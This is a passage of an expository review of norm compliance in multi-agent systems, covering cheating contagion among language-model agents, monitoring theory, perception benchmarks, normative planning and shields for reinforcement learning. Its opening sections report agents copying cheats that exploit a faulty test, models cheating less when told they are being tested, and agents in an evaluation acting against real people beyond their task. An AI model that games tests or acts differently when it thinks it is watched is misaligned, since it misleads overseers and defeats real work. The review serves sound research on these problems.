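Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. In another experiment without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Over three rounds, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%, or only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate test, agents met the second problem in the same conversation as the first.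 Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. This fits with how the models work, since their parameters stayed fixed and only their input text changed.

Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

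Similar things have happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, including fraudulent ones, and other agents found them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a message board. It adds that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board influenced them.

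A missed violation can therefore do more harm than in the calculation for the corridor camera, where an agent that entered on red undetected simply paid no fine. If other agents read a log that records its crossing as a success, one missed violation can lead to many more. A monitor that wrongly approves violations may then be worse than no monitor, because other agents trust its approval.

### Whether conduct in a simulation predicts conduct outside it

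Unlike a simulated driver, which runs the same program whether or not the road is real, a language model reads a description of its situation and may draw conclusions about the experiment itself. For example, it may recognise the game. Textbooks discuss quantity-setting markets like the one with two firms at length, so a model could divide the market because its training text describes firms doing so. Anagnou and Salge raise this possibility for another well-known problem, in which people decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Renaming the bar made no difference, but the models could still have recognised the problem's structure.

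Models may also suspect that they are being tested. Pierucci and colleagues point to benchmarks showing that models can behave differently in tests and in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in fewer than a tenth of runs, down from about a third, while the previous version's rate barely changed. peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, a simulation that looks like a test will make such a model seem more compliant than it is in real use. Monitoring the model in real use could reveal the difference, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

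The opposite error is also possible, since an agent that believes nothing is real may break norms it would otherwise follow. Conduct in a test can have real consequences. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that agents in one of AISI's security tests acted against real people, beyond what their task allowed, and that other organisations have had their own incidents.

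A single adjustment cannot correct both errors, because one makes agents look better than they are and the other can make them look worse. Comparisons between mechanisms may be more reliable than the rates if suspicion affects every version of the experiment equally. That is doubtful for the market study, where agents under the governance graph received notices in every round that a regulator was watching.

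Adding or removing a line about testing, as peralice did, gives a first indication of how much a result depends on whether the model treats the situation as a test. Anagnou and Salge suggest going further by reconstructing situations from the logs of deployed systems and replaying them with one feature changed, such as the agents' means of sanctioning one another. Regimentation depends least on whether the agent treats the situation as a test. For example, a guard that checks a file's original permission blocks a forbidden transfer either way, unless the agent can bypass it.

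## Perceiving which norm applies and whether it was broken

A guard program that reads a file's permission from a database can rely on the answer. In most simulations, agents' observations are just as reliable. The simulator stores every agent's position, and when a corridor agent observes the three cells ahead, the simulator copies their true contents into the agent's input, so the agent sees only part of the corridor but sees that part correctly.

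An agent that receives camera images has to identify what they show from the pixels. It may mistake a departing agent for an oncoming one and back out unnecessarily, or miss an oncoming agent in poor light and collide with it, a risk that automated cars share. Its directives stay the same, but it now applies them to what it believes it has seen.

### Three perception tasks

Norms require agents or monitors to do three things that a simulator usually does for them:

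- Recognise the situation that activates a norm. An agent in the west room has to notice an oncoming agent in the corridor before it decides whether to enter. The present scene is enough, but the agent must pick out the fact that matters.
- Detect a violation by another agent. To find out whether an agent spent more than twenty steps in the corridor, a monitor has to recognise the same agent at two different times.
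- Infer an unstated norm from behaviour. A newcomer sees agents from the west wait and has to work out whether a rule requires it.

Each task can fail through an error of perception or an error of judgment. Reporting an agent in an empty cell is an error of perception, while correctly seeing a repair robot enter a cell but overlooking its permission to do so is an error of judgment. *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems*
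divides the software along the same line. Observers report what agents do, and monitors decide whether the reported behaviour complies with or violates a norm, much as counts-as rules classify a move between cells as "entering".

### When a monitor can tell compliance from violation

Suppose the corridor has a single camera, at its west end. An agent enters in step 1 and has not come back by step 21. It may have left at the east end or still be standing in cell 3.

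Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal account of such cases. A norm N is the set of acceptable runs. For each run r, a monitor m has a set m(r) of runs that it cannot rule out. It reports:

- a violation if no run in m(r) belongs to N;
- compliance if every run in m(r) belongs to N;
- neither if m(r) contains runs of both kinds, as it does for the camera at the west mouth.

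A monitor is sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every violation. Soundness follows whenever m(r) includes what actually happened, because if all the runs in the set violate the norm, the actual one does too. Completeness depends on whether the monitor can observe the facts that the norm is about. (Bulling and colleagues call a wrongly reported violation a "false negative", which most authors would call a false positive.)

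Several incomplete monitors can be complete together. In an example similar to the corridor, two cars approach a bottleneck from opposite sides and can only wait or drive forward. The left car must not enter while the right car is waiting to enter, and the two must never be inside together. Each of three monitors returns the answer to one yes-or-no question about the moment when the left car enters. If the left car never enters, all three return "yes" by default.

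| What the left car does | Does the right car keep waiting outside? | Does it stay inside? | Does it enter at the same moment? | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enters | yes | yes | yes | obeyed |
| Enters ahead of the right car | yes | no | no | violated |
| Joins the right car inside | no | yes | no | violated |
| Enters together with the right car | no | no | yes | violated |
| Enters as the right car leaves, or later | no | no | no | obeyed |

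On its own, a "yes" from the first monitor could mean either a violation or a car that never moved. The monitors' combined outputs distinguish every violation from every compliant run. Deciding whether a set of monitors can do this is about as hard as checking a temporal-logic formula against a model.

Adding monitors also takes more resources. Criado's *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* challenges the usual assumption that monitoring needs no resources or has an unlimited supply of them, and presents a monitor that selects which resources to deploy.

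### Replacing a norm with one the monitor can check

In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) change the norm rather than the monitor. Their monitor can test a fixed set of yes-or-no conditions in each state. They look for a norm that uses only those conditions, that agents violate only when they also violate the original, and that lets the monitor miss as few of the original violations as possible.

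In one example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 mph, and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. A camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70, so the ban on driving at 70 or 80 becomes a ban on driving at 80. Drivers at 70 go unpunished, but nobody is fined for driving at 60.

For a norm with condition c, content φ and deadline d, the general method is:

- Obligation: (c, **O**(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, **O**(φ⁺), d⁻)
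- Prohibition: (c, **F**(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, **F**(φ⁻), d⁺)

A minus sign marks the broadest checkable description that is true only where the original is true. A plus sign marks the narrowest checkable description that is true wherever the original is true. With these substitutes, a prohibition covers fewer acts and may end sooner, while an obligation becomes easier to fulfil. For instance, a university may require lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, so a lecturer who sends a grade and some filler passes.

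Alechina and colleagues argue that norm-aware agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. This knowledge has a drawback for the designer, because a driver who has it and cares only about fines will drive at 70.

An operator cannot always reword a norm, for example when it is part of a contract or a law. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* instead reconstructs actions the monitor missed. If a camera sees an agent in cell 2 and, two steps later, in cell 4, the agent must have passed through cell 3. In simulations with random norms, reconstructing actions in this way let the monitor detect more violations.

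### How often an accusation is right

An approximated norm protects compliant agents only if the monitor's answers are true. A camera with a trained classifier sometimes gives false ones. Suppose that 2% of actions are violations, and that the monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other actions. Out of 10,000 actions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 190 | 10 | 200 |
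| Other actions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged actions, or about 28%, are violations. In general, if v is the share of actions that are violations, p the detection rate and q the rate of false accusations, the share of correct flags is

pv / (pv + q(1 − v))

The monitor is fairly accurate, but it checks 49 compliant cases for every violation, which lowers the share of its flags that are correct. If violations became rarer, that share would fall further, to about 9% at a 0.5% violation rate.

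An automatic fine on every flag could still deter violations. For an agent that gains 4 points by entering on red, a fine of 5 would satisfy the deterrence condition, although 72% of the fines would go to agents that had done nothing wrong. Harsher automatic sanctions do more damage. If the system removes agents after three flags, one that never violates a norm lasts for 60 actions on average.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. Running the same classifier on the same image again would only repeat its mistakes. An independent check with the same error rates would confirm about 180 of the 190 correct flags and 25 of the 490 wrong ones, raising the share of correct flags to 88%. To raise that share to 95% without a second check, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one compliant action in a thousand. It therefore makes sense to let a single flag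 trigger a closer look or a small, refundable fine, and to require independent evidence before a suspension or removal.

A language model may be a poor choice for deciding what happens after a norm violation is flagged. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares how language models and people expect others to react to violations, and finds that the models expect more punishment and intervention. People most often do nothing, which may also be the appropriate response.

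Fines are also less useful against violations caused by misperception. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) distinguishes strategic violations, which benefit the agent, from inadvertent ones, which do not. An agent that misread a red light did not choose to violate the norm, so a larger fine would not deter it.

### Inferring a norm from behaviour

An agent that joins an open system may find that the system's norms are not written down. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes two ways to learn them. The more common one looks for signs that an agent has violated a norm and learns the norm from the situation where the violation occurred, so it cannot learn a norm that every agent obeys. The paper's own method learns from compliant agents instead, and needs an extension to handle agents that occasionally violate a norm.

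Probabilities are one way to allow for such violations. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that a norm requires eastbound agents to give way. It assumes that agents wait in 95% of encounters if the norm exists and in 50% if it does not. After seeing five agents wait, it should put the chance at 73%. If a sixth agent enters without waiting, the chance drops to 22%. If the newcomer had assumed that agents always obey the norm, this one violation would have reduced the chance to zero.

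*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* gets such probabilities from planning. The learner computes what a planner would do if a candidate norm were in force and compares that with what the other agents do. Seeing an agent give up time or reward in the way a norm requires is therefore stronger evidence for the norm than seeing it act as it would have without the norm. Because 20 candidate norms have over a million possible combinations, the learner tests each norm as if it were the only one.

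The method also assumes that the other agents know the norms for certain. If they are newcomers too, the learner may treat their guesses as evidence of the norms. The method assumes full observability as well, so a learner with a camera would first have to recognise what the others were doing.

### Tests on text, pictures and video

Multimodal language models accept images or video as well as text, so in principle one model could both recognize what is happening and judge whether it breaks a norm. Stronger models have since replaced all the models in the following tests, so the types of error are more informative than the scores.

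*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, March 2026) evaluated models on 30 short stories and on the same stories as four-panel comic strips. The stories covered five norms, such as not littering and keeping one's place in a queue, with six versions for each norm. In two versions, a character obeys the norm, with or without praise. In three, a character violates it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander also punishes others for failing to react. The models answered eight questions per story, six of them with yes or no.

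| Model | Correct on text | Correct on images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Intern-VL3 (average of the two) | 94% | 82% |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| All five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The scores are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer to most of the yes-or-no questions is "no". A program that answered the two open questions correctly and said "no" to everything else would score 77%, about what LLaMA-4 Maverick scored on images.

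Both formats tell the same stories, so the difference in error rate between them roughly measures perception errors. The rate rises from about 5% on text to 16% on images, so about two thirds of the image errors are associated with the pictures. Some of these may be due to the drawings themselves, since two outside readers, who each checked one norm, also agreed slightly less with the answer key on the comics than on the text. The version with punished bystanders was the hardest even in text, where the errors were errors of judgement because there were no images to misread.

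Chowdhury and colleagues suggest Qwen-2.5VL for robots that identify and punish violations. However, two thirds of their stories contain a violation, a far higher share than a robot would normally encounter. If 2% of actions were violations, and a robot caught 85% of them but wrongly flagged 15% of other actions, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

*VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven video models could tell if a character followed or violated a given norm in 15-second clips from American and Chinese television shows. On a measure that gives equal weight to both answers, the best scores were 71.5 out of 100 on the American clips and 64.9 on the Chinese ones. Always answering "followed" would score about 39 and 45, respectively. When the models had to justify correct answers, they were worse at citing gestures and facial expressions than at citing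 speech, which suggests a weakness in visual perception.

In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to watch a first-person video and choose the most appropriate next action and the reason for it, each from five options. The best model got both right on 53.7% of 1,853 questions, compared with 92.4% for humans. Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed over 70% of errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception.

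Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, put GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in 550 simulated scenes with an everyday goal and a norm that the instructions did not mention. For example, the model had to reach a bin across a road that had a pedestrian crossing. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

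| Added to the prompt | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that finding the relevant visual evidence is harder for the models than knowing the norms. This seems to contradict Rezaei and colleagues, who found that most errors came from reasoning. But the models in *NormAct* also received a version of each image with numbered objects, which helped them see what was there. The description of the facts gave them more than visual help, because a person had already selected what mattered. In one task, it even included an instruction to consider whether to enter someone else's bedroom.

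Both results are consistent with a failure between perception and judgment, in which a model detects the pedestrian crossing but does not treat it as a reason to change its route. Corridor agents do not face this problem because their programmer decided in advance that they needed to consider only the contents of three cells.

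## Planning and learning under norms

An agent can recognise every norm that applies to it and still get into a position where it has to break one. Suppose the corridor runs on a timetable: agents may enter from the west only in steps 1 to 4 of every 20 steps, and from the east only in steps 11 to 14. An agent in the west room must deliver a parcel to the east room by step 15. It also has the goal of a full battery, which takes five steps at the charger. Its plans form a small tree:

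- Enter in one of steps 1 to 4, with the battery partly charged. The parcel arrives by step 10, and the agent breaks no norm.
- Charge in steps 1 to 5, and then either:
  - enter out of turn in step 6. The parcel arrives in step 12, but the agent is in cell 6 in step 11, when agents from the east may start to enter.
  - wait for the next turn and enter in step 21. The parcel arrives in step 27, which is 12 steps late.

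No norm forbids charging, so a check on the next action would allow it in all five steps. But once the agent charges in step 4, it can no longer comply with both norms, and the check doesn't detect a problem until step 6.

Early choices can restrict later ones through location as well as through deadlines. In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a plan in which an agent surveys a site, clears it and then builds a refugee camp and its roads, all at the same coordinates. If a norm limits where the agent may clear land, complying with it also limits where the camp can go, and therefore which building norms the agent can still meet. Their method goes through an existing plan and tracks which norms each action would switch on or off. It then picks the options with the best overall balance of rewards for compliance and penalties for violations.

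### Putting norms into the search for a plan

Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, builds the plan itself with the norms in view. The later of the thesis's two methods works as follows:

1. The designer writes each norm as three conditions: A activates it, M must hold while it is active, and D ends it.
2. The planner adds the norm's status to its description of the world.
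3. It searches through sequences of actions and updates the status after each one.
4. A new violation activates a second norm that requires a repair, such as paying a fine.
5. The planner accepts only plans that reach the goal and leave no norm active at the end. Among these, it looks for the cheapest.

In simplified notation, the update in each step t is:

activeₜ = (Aₜ ∨ activeₜ₋₁) ∧ ¬Dₜ

violatedₜ = activeₜ ∧ ¬Mₜ

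For the parcel, A is "the agent has just received the parcel", M is "it is step 15 or earlier" and D is "the parcel is in the east room". A plan that enters the corridor in step 21 gets the status "violated" from step 16 on. The planner detects this before the agent takes its first step. Without the last condition in the list, a plan could reach the goal and stop before the agent paid its fine.

Panagiotidi tested the idea on a simulated motorbike courier with two pizzas to deliver in Barcelona. Driving the wrong way up a street costs a fine of 30, speeding costs another 30, and a late delivery costs 10 penalty points. With equal weights, the cost of a plan is

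3 + time/30 + points/10 + fines/60

The seven runs varied the two delivery deadlines and the weights:

| Run | Weights (time, points, fines) | Deadlines (minutes) | Norms the plan breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 35 and 29 | none |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 21 and 9 | none |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 17 and 9 | wrong way |
| 4 | 1, 1, 3 | 8 and 14.5 | late delivery |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 8 and 10 | wrong way, speeding |
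| 6 | 8, 1, 2 | 10 and 7 | late delivery, speeding |
| 7 | 13, 1, 2 | 10 and 7 | all three |

Runs 2 and 3 show the trade-off. The reported costs imply that the legal route takes 23 minutes and the shortcut 16.5. In run 2, the courier takes the legal route, which costs 3.77, because the shortcut, with its fine, would cost 4.05. In run 3, the courier takes the shortcut because one deadline is four minutes earlier, so the legal route would bring 10 penalty points and cost 4.77.

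Panagiotidi's first method wrote each norm as a single temporal-logic formula, which the planner checked in every state of the search. Runs took up to five minutes, and some never finished. The later method found the same plans in 0.99 to 4.96 seconds, evaluating 40 to 664 states. Panagiotidi changed both the planner and the way norms were written, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the speedup. The test problem was also small, with three norms and two deliveries, and the planner has to track every possible instance of every norm.

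### Trading goals against violations

The courier had to deliver both pizzas. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents*, let an agent drop some of its goals. Each goal g has a value v(g) and each norm n a violation cost c(n). A plan must achieve at least one goal, and its utility is

U = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n)

where the first sum covers the goals that the plan achieves and the second the norms that it violates. Actions take time and can overlap. A norm names an action that triggers it, an action that it requires or forbids, and a deadline.

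Invented values turn the parcel example into a trade-off between a goal and two violations. The delivery is worth 20 and the full battery 6. The penalty is 10 for entering out of turn and 4 for a late delivery.

| Plan | Goals | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter by step 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Charge, then enter out of turn | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| Charge, then wait for step 21 | 26 | 4 | 22 |

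The agent charges, waits and delivers late on purpose. A designer who wants the parcel on time has to raise the penalty for lateness above 6, the value of the full battery.

In an example from Shams and colleagues, an agent has two goals after an earthquake: a hospital worth 25 and a survivors' camp worth 18. One norm forbids starting a shelter within three time units of detecting shocks, and each violation subtracts 5 from a plan's score. The program finds three plans. The first achieves only the hospital goal and scores 25. The second achieves both goals but violates the shelter norm twice, so it scores 25 + 18 − 10 = 33. The third achieves both without a violation and scores 43.

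The third plan is no safer than the second, though, because both start the shelter at the same time. It only leaves out two further checks for shocks that the second plan makes shortly beforehand, each of which triggers the ban. When an agent's own action triggers a norm, the planner can avoid the violation by avoiding the action, which here means not checking for danger. A designer could prevent this by tying the ban to the shocks themselves or by adding an obligation to check.

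Shams and colleagues prove that their program's answers match the formal definition of a plan, but they present the program as a proof of concept and report no running times. The user has to find a suitable maximum plan length by experiment.

### Weighing violations when outcomes are uncertain

Both planners assume that the result of each action is certain. In the corridor, entering in step 6 does harm only if another agent enters from the east in step 11. Suppose the norm forbids blocking an oncoming agent, rather than entering out of turn, and a violation still subtracts 10 from the plan's utility. If the chance of an oncoming agent is 30%, the expected loss is 3, and the utility of entering in step 6 rises from 16 to 23, the highest of the three plans. If the chance is above 40%, waiting is better again.

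Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, automate this kind of calculation. Their agent has a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each result of each action. Software turns every norm into an automaton, a small machine whose state records the past events relevant to the norm. The planner runs these automata alongside the model. At each step, the agent can keep or suspend each norm, and suspending one adds a penalty equal to its weight. Penalties are multiplied by 0.99 for each step into the future. The planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty.

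The test case is a simulated vacuum robot that shares two rooms with a human. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not talking over the human 5, avoiding damage to the robot 200, and preventing injury to the human 40,000.

| Situation | Cost of vacuuming at once | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle that dries in three steps and damages the robot | 200 | Wait: 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 |
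| Broken glass, human may walk in | 200 | Leave it for one step: at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 |
| Broken glass, human on the phone can be warned | 200 | Warn, then leave it for good: 0.8 × 0.99 × 5 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |

The robot waits for the puddle to dry, damages itself to remove the glass, and interrupts the phone call if a warning is possible. All three choices seem sensible, but the last depends on the discount factor. If the factor were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass for good would be 200 rather than 100, and the total penalty of 203.98 would lead the robot to vacuum the glass and damage itself instead. A reader could not see this from the norms and their weights alone. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

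The larger obstacle is computing time, which grows exponentially with the number of norms. At each step the robot can keep or suspend each norm, so four norms give 16 combinations and twenty give over a million. The robot also needs to know all the probabilities in advance.

Weights let many small violations outweigh a serious one. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) limits this by sorting rules into priority levels. The agent trades off rules within a level by weight, but never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy lower-priority ones, however many there are. This suits a ban on injuring people but is harsh when the risk is tiny. If the ban on blocking others ranked above the parcel's deadline, the agent would wait until step 21 even if the chance of an oncoming agent were one in a thousand.

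### Penalties in the reward

A planner needs a model of what its actions do. In reinforcement learning, an agent can start without one. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns which action in each state leads to the most reward over time. The obvious way to add a norm is to subtract a penalty w from the reward r whenever the agent violates it:

r′ = r − w · violation

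where "violation" is 1 or 0. Because the agent learns to maximise the total over time, it can learn to avoid states that lead to a penalty later. After enough runs with the parcel, it would come to leave the charger by step 4 if being late or out of turn cost more than a full battery brought in.

Penalties work badly for norms that depend on the past, such as the twenty-step limit in the corridor, unless the designer adds the relevant history to the agent's state. If the state contains only the agent's position, the same state and action sometimes bring a penalty and sometimes don't, and the agent learns an average of the two. Tracking the norm's status, as the planners do, solves this. Penalties also work badly for strict bans, because the agent will break a ban whenever the reward is high enough, and it normally has to break the ban during training to discover the penalty.

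Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, points out that researchers have paid little attention to how to choose penalties and where to apply them. In Neufeld's method, a theorem prover uses the norms to determine whether an action should be punished, and the agent learns compliance and its ordinary task as two separate objectives. The method worked regardless of the size of the punishment, and with several ways of combining the objectives. The size would plausibly not matter if the agent puts compliance first and considers its task only when choosing between equally compliant actions, because doubling every punishment would not change how the actions rank.

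### Shields that remove forbidden actions

A shield blocks actions instead of penalizing them. The designer supplies a model of the relevant dangers and a rule in temporal logic. Software computes the set of states from which the agent can still avoid a violation, and the shield removes any action that would take the agent outside this set. In the parcel example, a shield would remove the option of charging in step 4. A shield therefore accounts for later violations, unlike a filter that checks only whether the next action is itself a violation.

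Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, compared removing actions with pricing them. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of three by three cells to the opposite side. The centre cell is off limits unless the cube first checks in at a yellow cell, which can turn a sign green. If the cube breaks the rule, the sign can turn red, which obliges the robot to stop. The planner looks up to three pushes ahead, using a model that has learned from images what each push does. It isn't a learned policy, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, but it holds everything else constant across 400 runs per version:

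| What the planner does with a predicted violation | Cube reached the goal | Run obeyed the ban on the centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Adds a cost worth half a cell of progress | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Removes the action | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Removing actions produced the most compliance but still failed in a third of the runs, because the planner removed only the actions that it predicted would violate a rule. Its predictions of the cube's position were off by 3.1 cm on average, in cells 13.3 cm wide. Adding a margin of 4 cm around the cube raised compliance with all the rules from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the success rate also rose. When the planner knew the cube's exact position, compliance was 93%.

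The success rate in the last row is therefore low mostly because the robot broke the ban by accident and then obeyed the order to stop, not because it obeyed the ban. The version that penalized violations reached the goal more often partly because it ignored the order to stop in about 62% of the steps where the order applied.

The numbers also depend on what "in the centre cell" means. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs of the version that removes actions under two readings that the written rule allows. The score was 65.5% when they counted the cube's whole area along its entire path, and 97.8% when they counted only where its centre came to rest.

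Shields do not handle norms well when those norms take effect only after another violation. If every available action breaks the rule, the shield must either block them all or not intervene, and neither helps the agent choose the least bad one. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) reports a related problem with a simulated merchant who collects wood and ore. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but every route through the forest passes through at least one. If bandits attack, the merchant must negotiate by handing over the goods. Training under temporal logic constraints did not produce this behaviour.

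### A supervisor that reasons while the agent acts

Neufeld handled the merchant with a program called the normative supervisor, which repeats a cycle in every step:

1. It translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions and one rule can defeat another.
2. A theorem prover derives what the agent must and must not do.
3. The supervisor removes the actions that would violate a norm.
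4. If it has removed them all, it brings back those that would cause the fewest violations.
5. The agent takes whichever remaining action has the highest learned value.

The merchant had to cross the first dangerous area and unloaded the goods when attacked. Later, when it had a choice, it took the safe route. The designer can change the norms without retraining the agent because the supervisor is separate.

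Neufeld then tried a game with chance, a miniature Pac-Man with one ghost. Eating the ghost earns points, but a "vegan" norm forbids it. Since the ghost's next move is unknown, the supervisor removes every move that could end in eating it. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate no ghosts. The share of games won fell from 68.5% without the supervisor to 46.6% with it, and the average score fell from 442 to 25. The missing ghost points explain part of the lower score, but not the lost games. Neufeld blames the small maze, where few cells are safe and removing one move often leaves only bad ones, and found that the disadvantage disappeared in a full-sized maze.

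Like the check on the parcel agent, the supervisor considers only the next action, so it would let the agent charge in step 4 and then forbid it to enter in step 6. Learning with penalties can provide the missing foresight, which may be one reason Neufeld concludes that the two techniques work best together.

It also handles norms of unequal importance badly. The fallback in the fourth step counts violations without weighing them, so an agent would choose one collision over two missed deadlines. Neufeld's remedy is to add a second copy of the more important norm, so that breaking it counts twice. That works for a pair of norms, but the norm against collisions would need eleven copies for one collision to outweigh ten missed deadlines.

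More recently, Waldner and colleagues moved the same kind of logic that Neufeld uses into the planner. The logical reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each push. In a second experiment, they added a rule in the middle of each run that the cube must return to its starting cell. They also reset the sign to white, which withdrew any permission to be in the centre cell. The cube was in the centre cell at the time in 152 of 400 runs, and in 114 of those the robot had moved it to a legal cell by the next step. They say that earlier systems that amended norms during a run did so without perception.

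### Learning norms from what happens to others

All these agents receive their norms from a designer. In older research, agents learned norms from rewards and punishments. In work by Sen and Airiau in 2007, norms emerged as agents learned from interacting with one another, but Kasenberg and Scheutz object that such agents don't represent norms explicitly. In 2013, Riveret and colleagues studied vicarious reinforcement, in which an agent learns from the consequences of other agents' behaviour. An agent that sees another fined for entering the corridor on red can lower its estimate of the value of entering without being fined itself.

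However, a sanction does not reveal which rule was broken. The fine could have been for running the red light, speeding or blocking somebody. Later methods therefore learn explicit norms and attach a probability to each, so the agent must decide how to act on a norm that may not exist. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* describes two ways to do this. With thresholding, the agent complies with every norm whose probability exceeds a fixed value. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities and plans as if that set were in force.

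The newcomer put the chance of a give-way norm at 73% after watching five agents wait, and at 22% after a sixth did not. With a threshold of 50%, it would always give way until it saw the sixth agent, and never afterwards. With sampling, it would give way in 73% of draws before that observation and 22% after it. Thresholding makes behaviour steadier and suits norms with serious consequences if broken. Sampling leads to more exploration, which helps when the agent is still very unsure but could cause a collision in the corridor.

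In Vaid's experiments, the punishment of a cheater did not stop most language-model agents from copying the cheat.

### Language models that plan

A language model can write a plan as a list of actions, which a program can then check for norm violations. Using Panagiotidi's two update rules, the program could track each norm's status through the sequence, find the first violation and send it back to the model for another attempt. This would not require the model to use formal logic or the program to have access to the model's internals.

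Experiments with simpler constraints suggest that this could help. When Abdullah X's guard blocked a forbidden transfer, the agent usually finished the task by a permitted route. Stating the constraint in the prompt was less dependable in *NormAct*, where Gemini 3 Pro did not always follow the stated norm.

A guard needs to recognise only one forbidden action, while a program that checks a whole plan has to predict the effect of every action in it. For the parcel agent, this takes little more than counting steps, as long as the other agents keep to the timetable. If one of them breaks down in the corridor, the program will approve a plan that it predicts will finish on time but that actually finishes late.

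## Norms for physical robots

A simulated agent breaks down in the corridor only if the experimenter writes a breakdown into the program. Real robots break down unprompted. They also lack several things that a grid simulation provides for free:

| What the grid provides | What a robot has instead | What can go wrong in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in which everyone acts at once | Continuous motion, with a separate clock in each robot | Two robots follow the same timetable a few seconds apart |
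| Actions that succeed | Wheels that slip and motors that stall | A robot that backs up one cell stops halfway |
| Exact positions | Estimates with an error | A robot reports that it has left while its rear is still in cell 6 |
| Instant messages | Delays and lost messages | An order to wait arrives after the robot has entered |

Directives can still control physical robots, and Bennett's closing case study applied them to mobile robots. But the directives' conditions have to refer to metres and seconds instead of grid cells and time steps.

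### Stopping before an occupied cell

One of the corridor's directives tells an agent to stay where it is if another agent stands in the next cell. On the grid, an agent that stays has stopped. A robot first has to detect the obstacle and then brake. Let v be its speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, b its deceleration and e the possible error in the measured distance. To stop in front of a stationary robot, it must start reacting at a distance of at least

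d = vτ + v²/(2b) + e

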